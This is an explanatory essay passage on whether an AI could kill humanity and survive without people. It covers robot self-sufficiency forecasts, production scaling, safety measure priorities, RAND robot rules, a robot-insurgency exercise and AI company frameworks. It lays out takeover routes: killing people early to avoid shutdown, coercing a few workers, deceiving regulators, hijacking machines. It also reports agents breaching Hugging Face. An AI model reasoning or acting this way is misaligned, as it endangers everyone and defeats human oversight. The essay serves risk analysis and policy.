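The calculation assumes that every machine can find energy and materials. This is a poor assumption because tiny machines would have to work with much the same chemicals and energy sources as bacteria, which can double much faster than once a day but run out of food, compete with one another and get eaten. Tiny machines would also have room for very few tools. People dominate other animals partly because of fire, furnaces and factories, none of which would fit inside a machine the size of a bacterium.

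Many tiny machines could work together as a larger organism, but then the few that drifted into a room might be too few to do any harm. That makes it less plausible that they could spread thinly through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. Smaller numbers could still be dangerous if they acted like germs. But if they could spread only from person to person, isolated communities would escape them, just as they might escape a disease.

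Nobody has built machines like these, so it is too early to measure the danger. The *Lancet* commission left out one proposed form of engineered life for the same reason, according to Dockrill. An AI might find a design that people had missed, but it would have to predict how the machines would behave in soil, seawater, sunlight and human bodies all over the world. Testing them outdoors could reveal the plan, but without such tests the AI would not know whether they worked at scale until it attacked.

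## How soon machines could keep AI running without people

An AI that killed everyone would also kill the people who replace its chips and repair its power lines. If it wanted to outlast humanity, it would have to wait until machines could do all of that work, and forecasts of when that will be possible differ by decades.

### Why an AI might have to wait

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI needs robots that can work without people if it wants both to kill everyone and to rule the planet afterwards. His reason is that an AI, unlike people, needs a constant supply of electricity. While it runs in a few data centres, people could defeat it by bombing them or cutting their power. Turchin also doubts that drone swarms alone could end humanity.

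In Turchin's scenario, an AI takes power in one country through human puppets. Robots there build more robots, including humanoids that operate machinery designed for people, and the AI attacks other countries only after this is done. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty and guesses that the building might take about a year. His scenario requires a robot economy the size of today's world economy, and a year seems far too short to build one. If the number of robots doubled every year, the AI would have only twice as many after a year as it started with.

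An AI would also have trouble building factories in secret. Timothy B. Lee, replying to readers of Understanding AI, pointed out that a large factory usually needs a permit, and that local officials would want to meet the boss and know what the factory was for. An AI that controlled a government could issue its own permits, but foreign governments might still notice the factories.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone for when AI would no longer depend on people. AI is self-sufficient if AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". At first they might grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build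 data centres and power stations. They would also have to cope with pollution from their own industry and with rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition depends on which machines are in place as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station with robots would not be self-sufficient if the owners still employed people to do the work. Cotra expects little time to pass between AI being able to replace workers and companies replacing them, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

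### Two forecasts

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated in the magazine Asterisk when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, or by about 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, or about 2076, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical and intellectual work at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that AI will first take over AI research, and that the resulting systems could probably learn mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking from far less data than today's AI needs. After that, the main task would be to put AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

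Lee bases his forecast on years of reporting about robots. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown a great deal, but they are still not everywhere. Waymo has working driverless cars, yet Lee expects it will be years before most taxis are driverless. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

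They disagree mostly about machines. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks there would not be enough good machines for it to control.

### Hands and repairs

Lee says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot but picking something up without crushing it is hard. The human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Cotra suspects that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. If she is right, better software could quickly make existing robots much more useful.

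Tesla's experience with its humanoid robot, Optimus, supports Lee. When Tesla trained the robots to sort parcels, their hands lasted only six weeks, according to 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), which cites another Chinese outlet. Each hand cost more than $6,000. Replacing the hands and other worn-out parts cost nearly $100,000 per robot per year. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that Tesla has since raised production about tenfold but still has trouble with the hands.

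Other companies are more optimistic. The robot maker 1X says its new hand can "match or surpass human capability" and that it can make 10,000 hands this year, enough for 5,000 robots, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. Tesla released a video of a robot hand assembling a watch and picking up a raspberry, but 박 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, thinks it is probably a concept video. Neither 1X's claims nor Tesla's video is good evidence of how long a hand lasts in daily work.

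Robots may not need excellent hands for most jobs. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if people redesigned other machines, for example by giving them bigger knobs. Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?* reports that customers of Agility, which makes a humanoid robot called Digit, care more about strength and durability than about human-like fingers. But Digit cannot yet swap its own hands, so technicians have to change its tools for each task. If no people were left, robots like this would stop working the first time they needed a different tool.

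Durability may be a bigger obstacle than dexterity. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. 박 reports that Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, told shareholders on 3 December 2026, "The robot does not have self-repair". Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn down.

Without people, repairs would decide whether the number of robots grew or shrank. Suppose each robot's share of the work adds up to *k* new robots a year, and each robot lasts *L* years. The population grows only if

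*k* × *L* > 1

If each robot contributes half a new robot a year, it must last more than two years for the number of robots to grow. Robots that could repair one another would last longer, but people or machines would still have to make the spare parts.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine, and much of this is not in any textbook. An AI that killed everyone would face the same problem in every industry at once.

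Cotra answers that companies would probably have trained AI on these jobs already, because automating them is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee is less sure about the profits. He thinks chip factories have already automated most routine work, so replacing the remaining staff might save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replies that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Automation could help it build more factories, including in countries that lack trained workers. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, notes that companies have less reason to automate the thousands of obscure suppliers behind a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work too, much as one language model learned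 to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions.

An AI could reduce this problem by learning from people before it killed them. If workers wore cameras so that AI could direct them, the recordings would capture much of what the workers knew, but less about rare breakdowns, which might not happen while anyone was recording.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and it is hard to know whom to include. A technician in a chip factory counts, but a miner, a lorry driver or the person who repairs the lorry might count too.

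The number of people needed to keep AI running could fall a long way before it reached zero. Cotra imagines an AI civilisation that runs on millions of robots and only thousands of people, who do the odd jobs that robots cannot. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because those jobs are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Other people would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables.

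The threat would change if an AI needed only thousands of workers to keep running, because it could find or control that many people much more easily. It would need the cooperation of about one person in 1.6 million if it required 5,000 workers, compared with one in 270 if it required 30 million. Cotra worries that at this point a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep an AI running after it had turned on everyone else.

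The kind of work AI still needs from people matters too. A few thousand engineers with rare skills would be very hard to replace if they refused to cooperate. But if the AI had the skills and needed people only for manual work, it could direct almost anyone through an earpiece. Lee thinks an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

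Humanity would not be extinct while those workers were alive. But an AI that had reached this stage could kill nearly everyone and then take as long as it needed to replace the remaining workers.

### How fast robots could multiply

*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 research note from the organisation Forethought, describes how physical production might speed up once AI can do most mental work. It expects three stages:

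1. **AI-directed human labour.** Better workers, better management and more people in manual jobs might together raise output about tenfold.
2. **Fully autonomous robot factories.** Robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. No single robot has to copy itself, because many different machines make one another's parts.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Machines shrink because small things can reproduce faster, as bacteria do.

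AI could not be self-sufficient in the first stage, which relies on human workers. It could become so during the second.

The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years. *The Industrial Explosion* uses two methods to estimate that the number could double in about a year once robots do all the work, although its appendix ends with a more cautious "few years".

One estimate starts from American factories, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. AI might cut that to a year or less by directing the factories better.

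The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would add to the cost, while free planning by AI would reduce it. Allowing for both, the estimate is about a year.

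Repair costs could change this result greatly. If parts cost $100,000 a year, as Tesla's reportedly did, the robot would earn $140,000 a year after repairs and take nearly nine months to pay for itself. If it worked day and night but no faster than an average person, it would earn only $20,000 a year after repairs and take five years, and if it replaced only one worker, it would never pay for itself.

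*The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that growth would accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Based on other industries, it suggests that robot numbers would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. As a rough limit on doubling speed, it cites fruit flies, which can double in number in days, and rats, which take about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but making more robots would also require making computer chips.

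### From 50,000 robots a year to 100 million

Humanoid robots are a useful case because they could work in places built for people. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. They had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), so the forecast looks reasonable.

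ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three different totals for humanoid robot shipments in the first half of the year: 19,100, more than 22,000, and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The differences hardly affect the calculation, since starting with twice as many robots requires only one fewer doubling.

Suppose yearly output has to grow from 50,000 to 100 million, the lower of the two numbers that Lee mentions. That is an increase of

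100,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2,000 times

Eleven doublings multiply output by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, which is just enough.

| Time for output to double | Time for 11 doublings | Output reaches 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.5 years | 2032 |
| 1 year | 11 years | 2037 |
| 3 years | 33 years | 2059 |

Doubling every year gives a date close to Cotra's, and doubling every three years gives one between Lee's 20 and 50 years. Much of their disagreement could therefore come from a modest difference in growth rates.

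Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the six-month doubling time matches the trend from 2022 to 2025. They don't expect that trend to be a reliable guide, because the numbers were tiny and most customers wanted the robots for research or publicity. For 2030, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids, while 박 reports that the research firm TrendForce expects more than two million. Starting from 50,000 in 2026, those forecasts imply a doubling every 9 to 14 months, which is slower than the 2022 to 2025 trend.

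The calculation doesn't account for some humanoid robots being more useful than others. Counterpoint Research found that over 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Factories took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent. Counting only those two groups would put this year's output at about 9,000 and add two or three doublings to the calculation. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports another count that puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent, perhaps because it includes robots in shops and shows as commercial. Many of the robots are also small. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* reports UBTECH's claim that it was the only company to deliver more than 1,000 full-size humanoids in 2025.

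A shortage of parts could slow the production of humanoid robots. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precise gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, a level that humanoid production would pass after three or four doublings. They expect suppliers to expand, and think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. If production doubled every year, it would reach only 800,000 in 2030, so reducers need not slow growth before then. The later doublings are much less certain. Making even 10 million humanoids a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants.

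Company plans are more ambitious. Tesla has started a production line with a target capacity of one million Optimus robots a year and expects to produce them at scale around the end of 2027, according to 凤凰网科技's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). Tesla has missed many earlier deadlines, and the line may produce fewer robots than its target capacity.

The number of robots at work also differs from yearly output. If output doubled every year and no robots wore out, there would be 100 million robots by 2036, a year before yearly output reached 100 million. But if their hands lasted only six weeks, those robots would need about 1.7 billion new hands a year.

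Other omitted factors would shorten the wait. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots could help build robots. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the 11 doublings would take about five and a half years instead of 11. Cheaper specialised machines could also do much of the work, so AI might need fewer than 100 million humanoids.

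### Ways an AI could kill everyone sooner

The argument that AI must wait applies only to an AI that wants to survive. Turchin accepts that an AI could kill everyone and itself without robots. Such an AI might be carrying out the wishes of a person who wanted everyone dead, or might have a goal it could achieve before the power failed. It would still have to last long enough to finish the killing, as the RAND team's fourth requirement implies.

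An AI could also kill people because it wrongly concluded that it no longer needed them. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research and many robots are at work, but nobody is sure whether the few people still involved are essential. If an AI killed everyone during that period and then could not make some lubricant or replace one type of valve, it would fail, but humanity would already be extinct.

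An AI might knowingly take that risk to avoid being shut down. Suppose people were about to replace it, and it estimated a 1 percent chance of surviving if it waited but a 5 percent chance of surviving without people. Killing everyone early would then give it a better chance of survival, even though it would probably still fail to survive.

An AI that kept people as workers would not have to wait for robots. Turchin notes that it could rule the world by enslaving people. This would be disempowerment rather than extinction, at least until the AI could replace its workers.

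The most serious gap in the argument is that an AI might survive without being self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. Her definition requires it to keep growing, but an AI could shut down most of its copies and run on what people had left behind. If it ran 10,000 chips that each lasted five years, it would use up 2,000 a year. A million chips taken from idle data centres would then last 500 years, if they did not decay in storage.

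It would still need robots to replace the chips and maintain a power supply, but perhaps thousands of them instead of 100 million. Lee concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could constantly repair or replace humanoids that broke down every week. It might then have decades to learn how to make new parts. Such an AI could be possible well before either forecast for full self-sufficiency comes true, though one failure it could not repair might end it.

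AI might not need robots if it could develop the tiny self-replicating machines that Cotra imagines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Robot production figures don't measure progress toward such machines.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Cotra most wants a detailed map of how the world makes and runs AI, showing what people and machines do at each step. Researchers could start with TSMC and the power stations that supply data centres, then estimate each year how many people it still takes to make and run AI. A fall from 30 million to 3 million in five years would support her forecast, while little change would support Lee's.

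Lee would watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what the robots can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. He regards humanoids as an early warning. If companies mostly bought specialised machines and hired people for the remaining 1 percent of the work, he would expect people to stay essential. Cotra would count automation of any kind, but says she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics made no progress at all.

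The robotics company RLWRLD has proposed DexBench, a common test of industrial handling skills for robot hands. *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (Ryu, Ahn and Cho, 2026) describes the test. Ryu, Ahn and Cho all work for RLWRLD, so it would be better if an independent group ran it. A skill test should also record how long each hand lasts. Another useful figure would be the hours of human repair for every 1,000 hours of robot work, including work on the machines that make the spare parts.

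These measurements might still miss the moment when AI could first manage without people. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls this stage "adequacy", meaning that machines could produce at least something in an industry if all the people left. She points out that nobody would hand over an industry to machines that could barely run it, so the stage could pass unnoticed.

Researchers could test for self-sufficiency by keeping people out of a working site, such as a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries. They would stock it with spare parts, let AI and robots run it while engineers waited outside, and record how long it ran before someone had to go in, and why. If a blocked filter stopped it within a week, self-sufficiency would be a long way off. If it ran for a year, they could repeat the test without the spare parts, and then at the factories that make the parts.

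## Which safety measures each view puts first

Governments and companies are choosing safety measures now, before anyone knows how soon AI could manage without people. Which measures deserve priority depends partly on which of the four views is right. Six measures bring out the differences:

- AI companies could develop their most advanced models more slowly while researchers work on alignment, which means giving AI the goals that people intend.
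- Companies that make DNA to order could screen the orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customers are.
- Operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure could harden them with better network security and manual controls.
- Robot makers could follow strict security rules and build in off-switches.
- Nuclear-armed states could leave every launch decision to people.
- Governments could limit general-purpose robots, which can do many kinds of physical work.

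None of the four groups has published a ranking of these measures, so the rankings below are inferred from their arguments. A rank of 1 is the highest priority, and the middle ranks are the least certain.

| Measure | Direct control adds little | Robots remove a human check | Automating the economy is the main danger | Weapons are the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and slower development | 1: a capable AI would get around other barriers | 3: robots need models that refuse harmful orders | 3: slower progress buys time, but even obedient AI could displace people | 4: weapons that obey orders can still escalate a war |
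| DNA screening | 2: an AI without robots would have to use hired laboratories | 6: it stops only one kind of weapon that robots could help build | 6: people could lose their farmland without any weapon | 5: disease is another means of mass killing |
| Hardening infrastructure | 3: hacking can replace direct control | 5: robots already on site could get around network security | 2: manual controls let people take over again | 2: hackers could fake an attack or worsen a conflict |
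| Robot security and off-switches | 5: robots are one route among many | 2: a hijacker would gain helpers that never refuse | 5: people can't switch off machines that feed them | 3: commanders must be able to stop weapons that malfunction |
| Human control of nuclear launch | 4: it closes one route, but an AI could deceive the people in charge | 4: an officer can doubt a warning, as Petrov did | 4: a war could make automated systems fail together | 1: the weapons already exist and can kill billions |
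| Limits on general-purpose robots | 6: an AI could hire people first and build robots later | 1: an AI would still need human accomplices | 1: the economy would still need human workers | 6: missiles and drones do not need hands |

The Physical AI Safety Institute wants more research into understanding, aligning and controlling robot models. It warns that tools for studying the inside of a language model may fail on the separate networks that produce some robots' movements. On this view, alignment research would deserve its third place only if it included robots. The institute has not asked for limits on general-purpose robots, although its argument gives a strong reason for them.

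### Where the rankings reverse

The views disagree most sharply about limits on general-purpose robots, which two groups would put first and two would put last. One reason to put them first is that an AI that still needs human accomplices is easier to stop if those people often refuse or talk. Critch's production web also depends on robots, because companies can't abandon people while they still need them to mine, build and repair things. Bostrom's argument implies that a superintelligence would hire people at first and build robots later, so the limits would only delay it. People who worry most about weapons would also put the limits last, because armies can kill with machines that do only one thing.

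Even a delay could protect the last survivors of an engineered disease, at least until an AI took control and ordered the robots itself.

DNA screening moves almost as far, from second place to last. An AI without robots would probably need a supplier's help to make an engineered disease, and a supplier that checked its orders might stop the plan without knowing that an AI was behind it. Screening is therefore valuable if the main danger comes through hired laboratories. It would not stop automated factories from taking over farmland or slow a war between automated armies.

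If an AI succeeded in an experiment like the weather-station project by using hired people, that would strengthen the case for screening and weaken the case for robot limits. Success only with robots would do the opposite.

### What all four groups could support

Every group has some reason to support hardening infrastructure. Hardening would make hacking less effective as a substitute for direct control of machines. Robots get their updates over networks, so better network security would also make them harder to hijack. Manual controls would let people keep water and power running if automated systems failed at the same time. Secure military communications would make it harder for hackers to fake an attack.

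Human control of nuclear launch should also be easy to agree on, because it costs companies nothing and most nuclear-armed states already say they support it. The harder task is making sure the people in control have enough time and independent information to reject a machine's advice.

Alignment research has wide support, but slowing development is more contentious because it costs companies money and may let rivals get ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why the company will not promise to follow its own recommendations for the whole industry if others don't. If one company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

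A group can support a measure without wanting to spend much on it. Someone who expects a superintelligence to get past every barrier may welcome manual water valves but would rather spend the next million dollars on alignment. The rankings matter most when money, political attention or expert staff are scarce.

### RAND's proposed rules for robots

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND have set out rules that governments could apply to mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones. They offer them as examples that would need more work before anyone adopted them. Their main proposals are:

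- **Keep general AI out of the controls.** Robots would run narrow AI made for navigation and a particular job. Human-level general AI could help to create that software, but it could not build or download robot controls without direct human authorisation and supervision.
- **Update robots only by wire.** A robot could receive new software only while standing still and plugged into an authorised charging station. Nobody could then change its software by radio while it was working.
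- **Restrict wireless signals.** A robot would accept them only from authorised sources, including an encrypted channel that let a human controller steer it away from danger. Passengers in a driverless car could still use the internet if their connection was separate from the car's controls.
- **Require safe ways to shut down.** A malfunctioning robot would first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and finally go somewhere safe to await repair. A drone with nowhere to land would crash where it could do the least harm.
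- **Make robots respond to warnings.** Transmitters could tell them to stay away from places such as oil refineries. Robots would also broadcast their location and condition, so that people could check whether an approaching machine was safe.
- **Limit strength and speed.** A robot that lifts elderly people might have a weaker grip, for example, and a gardening robot might move slowly.

They also want engineers to prefer specialised designs, because a hijacker could do much less with a robot vacuum cleaner than with a humanoid. The idea comes from the cybersecurity principle of least functionality, which means leaving out anything a system doesn't need for its job. A robot that never has to pick anything up would have no arms, and one that needs only simple software would not carry a computer able to run a large AI model. Manufacturers would have to justify each extra ability to a regulator.

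Vermeer and colleagues would base the rules on the place as well as the robot. A vacuum cleaner could work in most homes and offices with few restrictions, but they would keep all robots out of military command centres and the Oval Office. They would ban the sale of armed, general-purpose robots run by general AI for any civilian use. They also suggest banning fully automated operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, unless the benefits justify the extreme risk. This last ban is especially relevant to extinction because it would keep people involved in making some of the most dangerous products.

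Some of these ideas are already law. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reports that drones in the United States must broadcast their identity, location and altitude. Britain requires drones to be able to land safely if they lose contact or a system fails. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation covers emergency stops and forbids machines to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". That requirement suits a specialised robot but is a poor fit for one that people can put in any room and ask to do almost anything.

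The proposal to keep general AI out of robot controls has become harder to apply since RAND published it in 2025. Google has shown a general-purpose model operating an arm and a four-legged robot, and companies advertise their robots as able to follow any plain-language request. Regulators would have to decide how many tasks a model could perform before it counted as general. A general AI outside the robot could also give a robot with narrow software a series of harmless-looking jobs.

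Requiring robots to receive software updates by wire at authorised charging stations would be most useful against someone trying to take them over by radio while they were moving around. An intruder who controlled a manufacturer's update service might still send malicious software through the stations. The rule would also delay urgent repairs to any robot away from its station.

### Cost, agreement and enforcement

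Vermeer and colleagues have serious doubts about their own proposals. The abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, so almost every restriction has an economic cost. They found few, if any, broad restrictions that a country could be sure it wouldn't regret. They also worry that American rules could help Chinese manufacturers, which would make the United States more dependent on robots that China might be able to exploit.

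People would first have to agree that a ban was necessary, and someone would then have to enforce it. Criminals might build forbidden robots, and companies might follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Inspectors might also struggle to check the very large number of robots that companies are likely to sell.

The difficulty depends on how many robots break the rules. Suppose that a country has a million robots and somebody has secretly altered 100 of them. If inspectors check 1,000 at random, the chance that they find at least one altered robot is about

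1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 10 percent

Inspectors would have to check about 30,000 robots to raise the chance of finding a violation to 95 percent. But if a manufacturer had broken the rules in half of its robots, checking only ten would almost certainly reveal it. Inspectors would therefore be much better at finding a secret robot army than a few robots in a hidden laboratory. A robot could also receive forbidden software after passing inspection.

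Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to start now, because changing designs and standards is cheaper before millions of general-purpose robots are in use. They compare the institutions they have in mind to the agencies that oversee American aviation. That comparison is encouraging about preventing accidents, but less so about robots that might try to deceive regulators, since aviation agencies don't usually face that problem.

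### An exercise in responding to a robot attack

RAND has also explored what officials would do if these precautions failed. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise, "Robot Insurgency", that they ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The fifty participants played the president's senior national security advisers in two-hour sessions. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and most of the others were policy analysts.

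In the first half, a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles and causing disruption across the country. There were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

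The players found that the United States lacked much of what they needed:

- **A quick way to identify the attacker.** If China was responsible, players saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further conflict, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. They could hardly do both.
- **Targeted shutdown.** They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off. Many robots might be imported, so foreign companies would have to help. Some players wanted physical switches, since a hijacked robot might ignore a command sent to its software.
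- **Backups and trusted communications.** Players wanted replacement systems for services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks they would use to organise a response.
- **Experts who could study the AI quickly.** Much of the necessary talent works for private companies, so the government would probably need their help.
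- **A plan.** They had no agreed way to find, track and disable compromised systems. They also disagreed about the public's role. Some thought that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The players did identify some steps worth taking no matter who was behind the attack. These included hardening infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

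People who fear escalation worry especially about uncertainty over who carried out an attack. An AI could start a war without access to nuclear weapons if it could make one country blame another for an attack. Better ways of tracing attacks might therefore prevent deaths that an off-switch could not.

The exercise shows what officials thought they would need, but not whether it would work. By the second half, the agents had spread so far that even a good plan might have come too late. Smith and colleagues want to run the scenario again with players who have some of the missing tools. An attack that kills 26 people is very far from extinction, though AI in control of factories might become more dangerous later.

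In a separate RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps. Companies and governments have no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they don't agree on the best warning signs. Attempts to contain an AI may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so early detection would help whether those resources were robots, computers or bank accounts.

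### Could society decline to connect AI to machines?

A much simpler policy would be not to connect AI to physical machines at all. Butler (2025), in *Embodied AI is the red line we cannot cross*, calls for an international treaty to do this. The treaty would bar AI from running power grids, water systems, air traffic control, weapons, nuclear facilities or satellites. It would also bar AI from operating aircraft, ships or military vehicles, or having a robot body. Driverless civilian vehicles would come under new rules, and governments would strictly regulate even the fixed robots in car factories.

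Butler's argument draws on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an international AI race ends with machines exterminating humanity. He thinks robots are the part of this scenario that people can still prevent. His proposal has the advantage that it could be carried out before anyone works out how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

How much such a treaty could achieve depends on how likely an AI's other routes are to work. In the earlier example of ten futures, never connecting AI to machines would prevent an average of 2.5 of the ten extinctions if those routes had a 90 percent chance of working (*q* = 0.9), and 6 if they had a 20 percent chance. The treaty would prevent fewer if countries broke it.

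Countries would have strong reasons to break an agreement to limit capable robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects enormous economic incentives to use them in many industries. Driverless taxis already carry passengers, and the Pentagon is organising a command for autonomous warfare. If one country doubled its robot output every year while an equal rival's output stayed the same, it would produce 32 times as many robots as the rival after five years. The rival might fear losing its industries or a war, even if both countries would prefer a world without such robots.

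Verification would be harder than counting missiles. A robot steered by a person can look exactly like one steered by AI, and new software could put AI in control of it. Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as a connection between an AI and a machine. An AI could tell a human operator, through an earpiece, which way to move the controls, without ever sending a signal to a motor. A strict treaty would have to cover that operator as well as the robot.

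Societies can still refuse automation in some places. Perlo and colleagues mention American dockworkers, whose union successfully challenged the automation of ports. The dockworkers wanted to protect their jobs, but they also kept people in a part of the economy that machines might have taken over. The European Union requires every drone to have a remote pilot who is responsible for the flight. The United States has been moving the other way, and an executive order from June 2025 will make it easier for drones to fly beyond their pilots' sight.

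A worldwide refusal to let AI control physical machines looks very unlikely, but keeping it out of a few critical sites looks feasible. Nuclear launch is the best candidate because few organisations control the weapons and no company loses customers by keeping AI out. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs might be another. A ban on household robots would affect millions of owners and many competing companies, so it would need much stronger public support.

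### What AI companies track

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. None of the three largest American developers of frontier models treats control of physical machines as a separate category of danger. Their frameworks are Anthropic's policy (current version in effect since July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

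| Company | Main dangers it tracks | Closest it comes to physical control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Robotics is one of the fields in which automated research could be dangerous |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | A model connected to equipment that can make a biological threat without human help |
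| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment | No separate threshold for robots or other machines |

Anthropic is concerned about AI that could do the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and robotics. For now, it tests only for automated AI research, which is easier to measure and could speed up progress in all the other fields. Its mention of robotics has therefore had little practical effect so far.

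OpenAI's biological threshold comes closest to the concern about robots. It covers a model that people could connect to tools and equipment to complete the whole process of making a dangerous biological agent "without human intervention". If a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-5 was similarly connected to Ginkgo's laboratory, but to work on a harmless protein and with a lot of human help.

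The three lists fit best with the view that direct control adds little, because they focus on weapons, hacking and manipulation, which an AI could use without a robot. But the companies may not accept the whole argument. They may have chosen abilities that they can test in a language model, and OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is measurable. Companies that don't make robots may also expect robot makers to handle the risks from robots.

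Google DeepMind can't easily give that answer because it develops robot models itself. It separately researches robot safety, and Perlo and colleagues cite its work on tests for robots as a sign of progress. But it could release a much more capable robot model without crossing any threshold written specifically for robots.

Hacking is receiving more attention. OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, August 2026). New monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing the company needs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such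 a model might gain control of machines it was never connected to, so stronger safeguards against hacking also protect against some physical harm.

### Money for robots and money for their safety

The Physical AI Safety Institute counted $18.7 billion in funding, with about $7.9 billion going to companies that concentrate on robot models and $10.8 billion to humanoid makers. Figure alone had raised $1.9 billion. The institute says that, as far as it knows, dedicated funding for the safety of robot foundation models "rounds to zero".

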